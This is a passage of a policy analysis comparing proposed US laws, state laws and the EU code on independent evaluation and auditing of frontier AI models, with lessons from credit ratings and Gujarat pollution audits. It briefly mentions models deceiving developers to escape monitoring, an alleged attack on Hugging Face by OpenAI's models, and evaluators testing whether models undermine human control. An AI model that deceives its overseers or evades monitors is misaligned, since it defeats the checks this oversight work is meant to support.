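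If the chance of the attack were 4 per cent, the expected damage would be $40 billion and Heron would fail. No existing test can distinguish a 1 per cent chance of an unprecedented attack from a 4 per cent chance. The IVO would also have to estimate the benefits, and experts in breaking safeguards have no special skill at that. IVOs would probably judge instead whether a developer's precautions match the best in the industry. That might work better than the definition, but a developer that disagreed with the judgment could point out that the bill requires something else.

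### What happens after a bad report

The bill requires a large developer to comply with its own framework, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a breach. It does not as clearly require developers to follow an IVO's recommendations. A very large developer must hire the IVO, give it access, respond to its report and publish the findings, or face the same daily fine. But the developer could apparently respond that it plans to take no action, as long as it responds on time.

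Heron's makers could therefore owe a fine for a vice-president's late signature on a form, but not for safeguards that fail against a common jailbreak. The under secretary might be able to close this gap through the rules, which must set minimum requirements for frameworks and cover "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". But that phrase may refer only to failings by the IVO, so Congress should state whether developers have to make the repairs.

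The fine also matters less to richer companies. A year of violation at $1 million a day costs $365 million. That is more than a fifth of a year's revenue for a developer that barely qualifies for the top tier, with $5 billion in total revenue over three years, but only 0.7 per cent for one with $50 billion in annual revenue.

A bad report has stronger consequences if the risk is imminent. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary may then choose to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

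Suppose the secretary serves a provisional order under the emergency procedure on 1 June. The company has until 11 June to request a hearing, and the secretary has another 30 days to hold it and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on 11 July. The provisional order lapses on 16 July, so the secretary has five days to replace it with a final order, which lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new written finding based on the facts at that time. The company can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but courts can't suspend a provisional order unless the challenge is constitutional. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring ten years in prison.

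How many models qualify would depend largely on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this would cover nearly any model with a material catastrophic risk, because a risk can be present today even if the disaster is unlikely for years. A narrower reading would require the harm itself to be close. Courts might prefer the narrower reading, since the literal one makes "imminent" almost meaningless.

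This procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June 2026, officials who feared such a risk from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable couldn't have used export controls. They would have had to state their reasons and let the order lapse after 45 days unless they made a formal finding. But this limit on officials applies only when imminent catastrophe is a substantial part of their reason. An official who cited a smaller danger, or relations with another country, could still use export controls. The government might find it easier to restrict a model over a lesser risk than over a catastrophic one.

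An emergency order can also come too late for a model with open weights. The order would cover modified versions and bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not someone who had already downloaded the weights and has no contact with the company.

### From the June draft to the November version

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the 269-page Great American AI Act draft of 2 June, which also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. LawAI argued that Congress shouldn't pass the draft as written, but that a similar bill that overrode less state law and included somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

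The July bill moved in that direction. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, describes it as the core of the June draft without the parts that seemed designed to win votes. The commentary still calls it a "visibility bill at heart", but one that now has a strong enforcement power, presumably the emergency orders.

Some definitions also changed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had found several differences between the June draft and the laws of California and New York. The draft exempted any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, didn't require the harm in a catastrophic risk to come from a single incident, and left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The July bill covers more developers and more incidents because it dropped the revenue condition for the lowest tier and added the deception cases.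 But it also added the single-incident condition, which excludes some harms. A model that helped 40 separate criminals kill two people each would have contributed to 80 deaths, but no single incident would reach the threshold.

The change to the override of state law is harder to rate. The June draft would have overridden for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill would override only state duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reports, but with no end date. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases of AI, and regulate companies that use AI instead of developing it.

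The July clause also applies to state laws that impose "new" duties. A lawyer could argue that a duty already in force isn't new. The sponsors don't seem to have intended that reading, because Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at the existing California, New York and Illinois laws.

In November, Hashim and colleagues report, Trahan released a revised version that no longer overrides stronger state laws. It keeps the IVOs and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards. The concession on state law lost the bill the formal support of Obernolte, who had long wanted federal law to override state rules on AI, though Trahan says they are still talking.

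### Schiff's MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill goes well beyond the disclosure measure that senators were discussing in September. It would put the regulator in the Commerce Department and require approval before an advanced model is released. IVOs would do the assessments, as under the FRONTIER Act.

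In September, Senator Schiff argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law should require every company to accept independent monitors inside its offices. He wrote that years of inaction on social media showed what happens when technology companies regulate themselves.

The MONITOR Act differs in practice from the FRONTIER Act when nobody has reached a decision. If Heron's makers plan to release it on 1 June but the outside testers need until mid-July, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the company release Heron on time with a transparency report, because it does not require a finished assessment before release. Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to wait for approval. A slow regulator could therefore hold back a harmless model for months under the MONITOR Act, or allow the release of a dangerous one under the FRONTIER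 Act. Which mistake is worse depends on how dangerous new models are and whether a bad release can be reversed.

An approval system also gives officials power over companies they dislike, so the statute would need clear criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The proposal is separate from the framework that Senator Cantwell released in October. Maloy is a Republican, and Hashim and colleagues call the bill the strongest of the three and the only bipartisan one.

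The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Testing before internal use matters because a company can lose control of a model it has not released. The models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders.

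CAISI could also require a developer to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow or on the resources it uses to build them, and to maintain a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. This power goes far beyond an evaluator's normal job of finding out what a finished model can do, because it would affect which models a company may try to build.

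In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors describe the federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. They also promise due process for developers and civil penalties for violations.

The draft's main weakness is delay. The secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the evaluators might not have to be in place until September 2028. That is still sooner than IVO reports could be ready under the FRONTIER Act, and it may be unrealistic because the government would first have to recruit the evaluators.

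### Anthropic's draft

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the bill, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

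The evaluators would not need a licence. Registration normally puts a firm's name on a list, while a licence means that an official has judged the firm fit for the work and can stop it from continuing. Without licensing, a developer could hire a registered but incompetent evaluator, and the government would have no simple way to object.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The draft covers risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade their developers' controls. The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures but also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. It lets the commerce secretary stop a model, and the developer can challenge the final order later. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic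 to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic's draft would instead require the government to show a court first that the risk is imminent.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. The second criticism also applies in part to the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency procedure would replace other federal powers over imminent catastrophes. But a secretary can sign an order faster than a court can hear evidence, which matters in an emergency. A court hearing, though, would better protect a developer from an official with a grudge.

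Anthropic told Politico that the draft contains sensible policies the company has advocated openly since June. The draft would also override some state laws. After criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

### State laws and the European code

No federal law yet requires an outside assessment of a frontier model. Three states have enacted laws on frontier AI. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

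California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Their frameworks must explain their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and their reports on new models must state how far third-party evaluators took part. A developer can meet the reporting requirement by stating that none did. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it. The law requires companies to follow their own frameworks, and the state can penalize those that don't, but no outside party has to check whether they comply.

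Like California's law, New York's RAISE Act doesn't require a third-party evaluation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

The American Enterprise Institute's description of Illinois's SB 315 covers disclosure and reporting, but it doesn't establish whether the law also requires an outside audit or when one would begin. Trahan's office lists SB 315 among the laws targeted by the July clause on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but a law could be on that list for any of those subjects.

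California may soon go further. When its new legislative session opened in December, members introduced several AI bills, including one on independent oversight of frontier developers (Newsweek, *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, 2026). One proposal would place independent safety auditors inside the companies (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). Trahan's November version of the FRONTIER Act would not block such a law, although the July version would have. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California is implementing SB 53, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance well beyond its borders.

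The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, but allows the developers to do this themselves. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter also commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models.

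The commitment has two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company has made a reasonable effort to find qualified evaluators, such as a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The second exception is understandable in a new field, but a company could abuse it by offering a low fee or impossible terms. After release, signatories must also give outside evaluators free access to the model to look for new risks.

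The act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the commitment on outside evaluators. A company that refuses to sign must show compliance in some other way, but it isn't automatically required to have an outside evaluation.

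The table compares the proposals with the laws and the code. It gives the latest known terms of the federal bills, except in the FRONTIER Act rows, which describe the July text.

| Instrument | Who tests or audits | Who licenses them | Access owed | What a bad result triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | A competent third party | Nobody | Unredacted records, staff and systems, possibly without notes or copies | Published summary; possible fines for breaking the framework |
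| FRONTIER Act, adequacy assessment | An IVO | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | Unredacted records, staff and systems, with narrow security limits | Recommended repairs; referral and a possible emergency order if the risk is imminent |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Probably the new Commerce regulator | Not reported | No approval, so no release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | No licence needed | A place inside the company before release or internal use | Commerce secretary may block release |
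| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators | Nobody | Not reported | Report to Commerce if the risk is imminent; government may go to court |
| California and New York laws | Developer, with outsiders optional | Nobody | None | Developer decides under its own framework |
| EU code of practice | Developer and qualified outsiders, with exceptions | Nobody | Enough access for the evaluation; free access after release | Developer must reduce the risk until it is acceptable |

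### Objections to private verifiers

When a private verifier (IVO) finds that a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, it is choosing how much danger the public must accept, which many people think only a government should decide. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The coalition also asked for audits to be compulsory and independent. The signatories include Consumer Reports and the research organisation FAR.AI.

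Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, defends the FRONTIER Act's approach because it doesn't fix detailed technical standards in law, so IVOs could update their tests without an act of Congress. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competition among verifiers would also help oversight keep pace with the technology. However, competing verifiers might not stay honest when developers choose them.

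King's argument is convincing for test methods, which go out of date. It is weaker for the acceptable level of risk, which doesn't have to change whenever someone invents a new jailbreak. Congress or the under secretary could set that level and still leave the tests to the IVOs.

Critics could also object to the legal protection that verifiers would get. Under the July bill, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed unless its wilful misconduct had killed or seriously injured someone. An IVO that carelessly skipped an obvious test would probably be protected. Even in a case of wilful misconduct, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in an ordinary civil case.

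There is a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A small testing firm couldn't pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and without protection it might be unable to buy insurance. The under secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if a model it verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the developer had ignored the IVO's warning about the problem, but revocation wouldn't compensate anyone who was harmed. A cap on damages would protect small firms while still making them pay for carelessness.

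Private firms also lack the secret information needed to test for nuclear weapons knowledge. The July bill lets an IVO bring in an organisation with special expertise, but it doesn't require a National Laboratory to accept the work. The government would have to take part in these tests whichever bill Congress passed.

### Objections to direct government testing

The government's main problem is capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology raised it in June when commenting on a proposal to require CAISI tests before a model's release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

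The SAFE draft would put a similar strain on the government. If CAISI placed four of its roughly 30 staff in each of six companies, only about six people would remain to design tests, study foreign models and run the office. Congress could fund more staff, and a private system would need the same scarce experts, but private firms can offer higher salaries than the government and don't have to wait for a yearly budget.

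Political control is a more serious objection, given this year's pause in CAISI's public reports and the loss of two directors. A president who wanted to help a friendly company, or punish an unfriendly one, would have more influence over government evaluators than over a private firm. Licensing wouldn't remove this danger, because the commerce secretary would appoint the official who issues the licences. But it would make interference harder to hide, since the under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on one of the grounds in the bill, while a manager can quietly reassign a government employee.

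Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to see problems the way its staff do. Banking offers some evidence, because American bank regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on trades made in London, although dozens of federal examiners worked on site at the bank. Senate investigators later found that the bank had withheld information from its regulator and the regulator had failed to follow up on warning signs.

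The case suggests that the SAFE draft's evaluators would need a clear right to the company's records, managers who rotate them between companies, and colleagues elsewhere who question their conclusions. The same precautions would make sense for the auditors that California may place inside AI companies. The case is a poor argument against having examiners, since outsiders with less access would hardly have done better.

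## How an evaluation market is expected to work

Most of the bills leave at least part of the testing to private evaluators. Section 102 of the Future of AI Innovation Act includes a "third-party ecosystem" among its aims, and the FRONTIER Act would create a market of licensed verifiers. In this scheme, public bodies provide methods and facilities, private evaluators use them, and developers, buyers and regulators act on the results.

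King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Government would set the objective, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet it. In King's version, CAISI would supply shared methods, each developer would choose its own verifier, and other officials would handle licences.

Suppose NIST publishes a procedure for measuring how often jailbreaks work. A testing firm applies it to Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, and 12 per cent of the jailbreaks succeed. Heron's makers improve their filters, a bank chooses a rival model with a jailbreak success rate of 3 per cent, and a regulator asks Heron's makers what went wrong. The next year, Heron's makers hire the same firm because customers trust its reports.

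This depends on four premises:

1. Developers, buyers or regulators want evaluations enough to pay for them.
2. Evaluators see enough of the model and the company to reach a sound conclusion.
3. Evaluators win clients by being rigorous and not by being lenient.
4. Somebody notices poor work and makes it costly.

### Demand for evaluations

Evaluators used to struggle to find developers who wanted their services. In a 2024 discussion of the forum post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a commenter from the biosecurity group SecureBio said they wanted to test models for biological risks before release but depended on AI companies to arrange it.

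That changed in September 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same, and the White House accord followed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything about its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders read the material and report their conclusions. A company that wants those conclusions to be believed has a reason to choose a strict evaluator.

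Developers also want other things from evaluators. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but customers and regulators can't rely on it as a check on OpenAI.

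King expects developers to avoid verifiers that are slow, incompetent or expensive. The preferences for speed and low prices have little to do with rigour. A company that plans to launch a model on 1 June has a reason to prefer a verifier that finishes in May, even if a slower one would find more problems.

As with voluntary disclosure, customers have little reason to pay for tests of dangers that mainly threaten other people. Demand for those tests has to come from a law or from a developer's wish to look responsible, which could fade when news coverage shifts to other topics. A law is more dependable, but it also forces companies to buy reports even when nobody trusts them.

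### Access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company before its release. The risk also depends on the company's alarms and how its staff respond to them, which a tester can't learn from the finished model. Apollo tests whether models deceive their developers and would gain work from deeper access, but the argument is sound.

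Outside evaluators' access to AI companies' models has grown quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit, that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the versions it was considering for launch. Early in 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company provided its most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

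In October six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they use company equipment and have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. These agreements are narrower than METR's arrangement with Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

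| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | Terms of publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's own risk teams do | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories and decides what belongs in them | EconoTimes |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
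| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | OpenAI |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | No results on models that OpenAI uses only internally; OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information | Transluce |
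| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internals of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire publishes some of them | Mowshowitz |

Altman had promised "employee-like access", and Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that no standards exist yet for this kind of work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard for evaluators' minimum working conditions, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document its own conditions, but developers haven't agreed to a common version.

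Under the rule on conversations, if an engineer tells Apollo's staff over lunch that someone switched off an alarm for two weeks, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip but also gives it some control over the evidence against it.

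Anthropic has already used the right to redact, in METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Faster research is a concern because it could produce dangerous models faster than anyone can test them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

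In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal but hadn't yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in the private version, where it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate a factor of 1.97 on one indicator, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. Nobody without access could have made these corrections, but outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning, so they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic.

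Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of a bank with resident examiners, but Anthropic could end METR's access, and a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The FRONTIER Act would meet much of this objection by giving the verifiers of the largest developers a legal right to unredacted records, though a developer could presumably still change verifiers.

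### Rigour and leniency

A developer can get a flattering result from honest evaluators by commissioning several tests and publishing only the best one. Suppose jailbreaks get past a model's safeguards in 10 per cent of attempts, and three firms each make 100 independent attempts. The standard deviation of each firm's result is √(0.1 × 0.9/100), or three percentage points. If the developer publishes only the lowest of the three figures, it will report about 7.5 per cent on average. Requiring every test to be registered in advance, as many medical trials must be, would show which results were missing.

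The FRONTIER Act would make it harder for a developer to hide an unfavorable evaluation, because a licensed verifier would have to send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer could still interview several verifiers before signing a contract and choose the one with the least demanding methods.

So far, the AI evaluators with the deepest access haven't been lenient. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Five months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access, which it probably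 wouldn't have done if it wanted a lenient evaluator.

Generalising from this would be risky, because METR is a non-profit under close public attention, and a commercial firm with investors might be less willing to annoy a client. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that hosts some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. The critical review suggests that these ties do not silence METR, though nobody can know what an evaluator without them would have written.

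### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies are the most worrying precedent for a market in which the assessed company chooses and pays its assessor. The agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to default, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. American financial rules long gave banks and other investors reasons to hold highly rated bonds, so borrowers needed ratings even if investors doubted the ratings' accuracy.

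The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crash, found that in 2006 the credit rating agency Moody's gave its top rating to 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. Of the mortgage securities with a top rating that year, 83 per cent later lost it. Part of the problem was that the agencies' models badly underestimated how many homeowners would default at once. Bias was also a problem, because an agency that demanded stronger security could lose the deal to a competitor.

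Competition may even have lowered standards. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies' ratings became more favourable and predicted defaults less well. This is a problem for King's argument that a market of verifiers would reward excellence, because rating agencies also had reputations to protect and track records that anyone could inspect.

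Ratings of ordinary company bonds held up much better in the crisis. One likely reason is that thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency can offend any one of them without losing much business, whereas a small number of banks put together most of the mortgage securities. Verifiers of frontier AI would have even fewer clients. A verifier with two clients that each pay $10 million a year would lose half its income if one left.

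### The Gujarat audit trial

Better evidence on how to reduce this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. The state certified the auditors and could decertify those who reported falsely.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator. It covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants in the existing system and put 233 into a new one with four changes:

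- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as would be expected if auditors were falsifying results to protect their clients.

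Auditors in the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors can't fully explain the change. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

The trial tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment or central payment would have achieved alone. A law that copied those two changes but left out the repeat measurements might achieve much less.

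AI evaluations are also harder to check than pollution tests. A second technician could return to the same chimney with a standard instrument and compare the reading with a legal limit, but no instrument measures how much a model would help someone make a pathogen, and two honest teams might disagree. Gujarat also had many auditors who could do roughly the same job, while only a few organisations can test a frontier model for deception. Randomly assigning one of three evaluators changes little if only one of them can do the test well.

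Assigning evaluators at random is also riskier for an AI developer than for a factory, which risks little by admitting an unfamiliar auditor for a day. A stolen copy of a frontier model's weights could be worth billions of dollars to a rival. The trial is strong evidence that letting the assessed party choose and pay its auditor can corrupt reports, even with certification in place, but it is weaker evidence about which alternative would suit AI.

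### How many evaluators there are

The VET AI Act would have the commerce secretary study whether there are enough capable evaluators. For now, developers' disclosures are a rough guide to the supply. In 2025, OpenAI named three private testers to the Future of Life Institute, METR, Apollo and Pattern Labs, and two of them were also among OpenAI's four assessors in 2026. METR has also examined Anthropic, Google and Meta, so a mistake in its methods could affect several leading developers at once.

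In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR stressed in 2024 that it hadn't meant to claim to have audited anything or provided "meaningful oversight". It has taken on much more since then, but Gyges still thinks it has too few staff to check Anthropic.

Apollo's pilot will take six people four months, or two person-years, to assess four claims about a single developer: that training didn't reward models for undermining human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that it hasn't occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. A permanent team of six at each of the accord's six signatories would require 36 people, slightly more than CAISI's whole staff, and few of them could also cover biology or hacking.

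*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that would work even if the developer tried to deceive its auditors. The OpenAI pilots are much closer to the lowest level, because they are short and OpenAI controls what the assessors see. If a law required the highest level soon, auditors would probably claim to reach it without doing so.

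Money could increase the supply of evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture, a large consultancy, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or at least $400 million a year combined. If half of that went to staff who cost $400,000 each, it would pay for 500 people. Training that many would take time, since the best candidates already work for developers, which can outbid almost anyone.

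Security costs make it harder for small firms to enter the market. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole an access key for public models in March and used up a lot of its credits. In May, others probed its systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it increased its spending on security. A university group that wanted the same access would have to pay for similar protection before running any tests. Rules strict enough to protect model weights will therefore tend to keep the market small.

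### Noticing poor work

Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, and would have the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves unreliable. This works best when failures are common, because they expose poor verification quickly. For example, if a restaurant inspector misses dirty kitchens, diners will soon get sick and reveal the mistake.

Catastrophes are much rarer. Suppose a careful verifier approves only models with a 0.05 per cent yearly chance of causing one, and a careless verifier approves models with four times that risk. If each oversees five models for ten years, the careful verifier has about a 98 per cent chance of overseeing no catastrophe, and the careless one has about a 90 per cent chance. A regulator that waited for catastrophes would almost never learn which verifier was careless, and when it did, the harm would already have happened.

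Smaller failures happen more often and reveal more. A regulator could record how often outsiders find a jailbreak within a month of a favourable report, or how often a verifier missed an incident that staff already knew about. It could also have a second team repeat part of the work, as in Gujarat. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary order an extra assessment, but doesn't require random assessments.

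To repeat an AI evaluation, a second team would need the same model, the same software and the unredacted evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that repeating an evaluation may require access to the model's weights, according to EconoTimes. She added that a weaker model may outperform a stronger one if the software around the agent is better. CAISI would be well suited to do some of this checking because it already has agreements with the leading developers, but it would need more staff.

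### Proposed remedies

Rules on conflicts of interest are the easiest to adopt. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. Such rules cover interests that lawyers can define but would miss some others.

Accenture, for example, is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but it has a commercial interest in the reputation of Anthropic's models because the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help Accenture's clients adopt them. The hope of being bought can also influence an evaluator. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Another firm in that position might consider the sale price before publishing a harsh finding. Rules could require evaluators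 to disclose takeover talks and any sales involving the developer's products.

The threat of losing a licence should deter careless work if the regulator is willing to carry it out. Suppose a verifier can save $200,000 by skipping a difficult test, and its licence is worth $5 million in future profit. Skipping the test doesn't pay if the chance of losing the licence is above 4 per cent. But if the regulator revokes a licence in only one out of ten cases it detects, it has to detect 40 per cent of skipped tests to have the same effect.

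A regulator with only three verifiers may well hesitate to close one, because that would leave its clients without the assessment the law requires. American prosecutors faced this problem in 2005, when they settled with KPMG rather than pursue a criminal trial that might have destroyed it. Arthur Andersen's collapse three years earlier had left only four large accounting firms. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a ban on taking new clients, would be easier to use.

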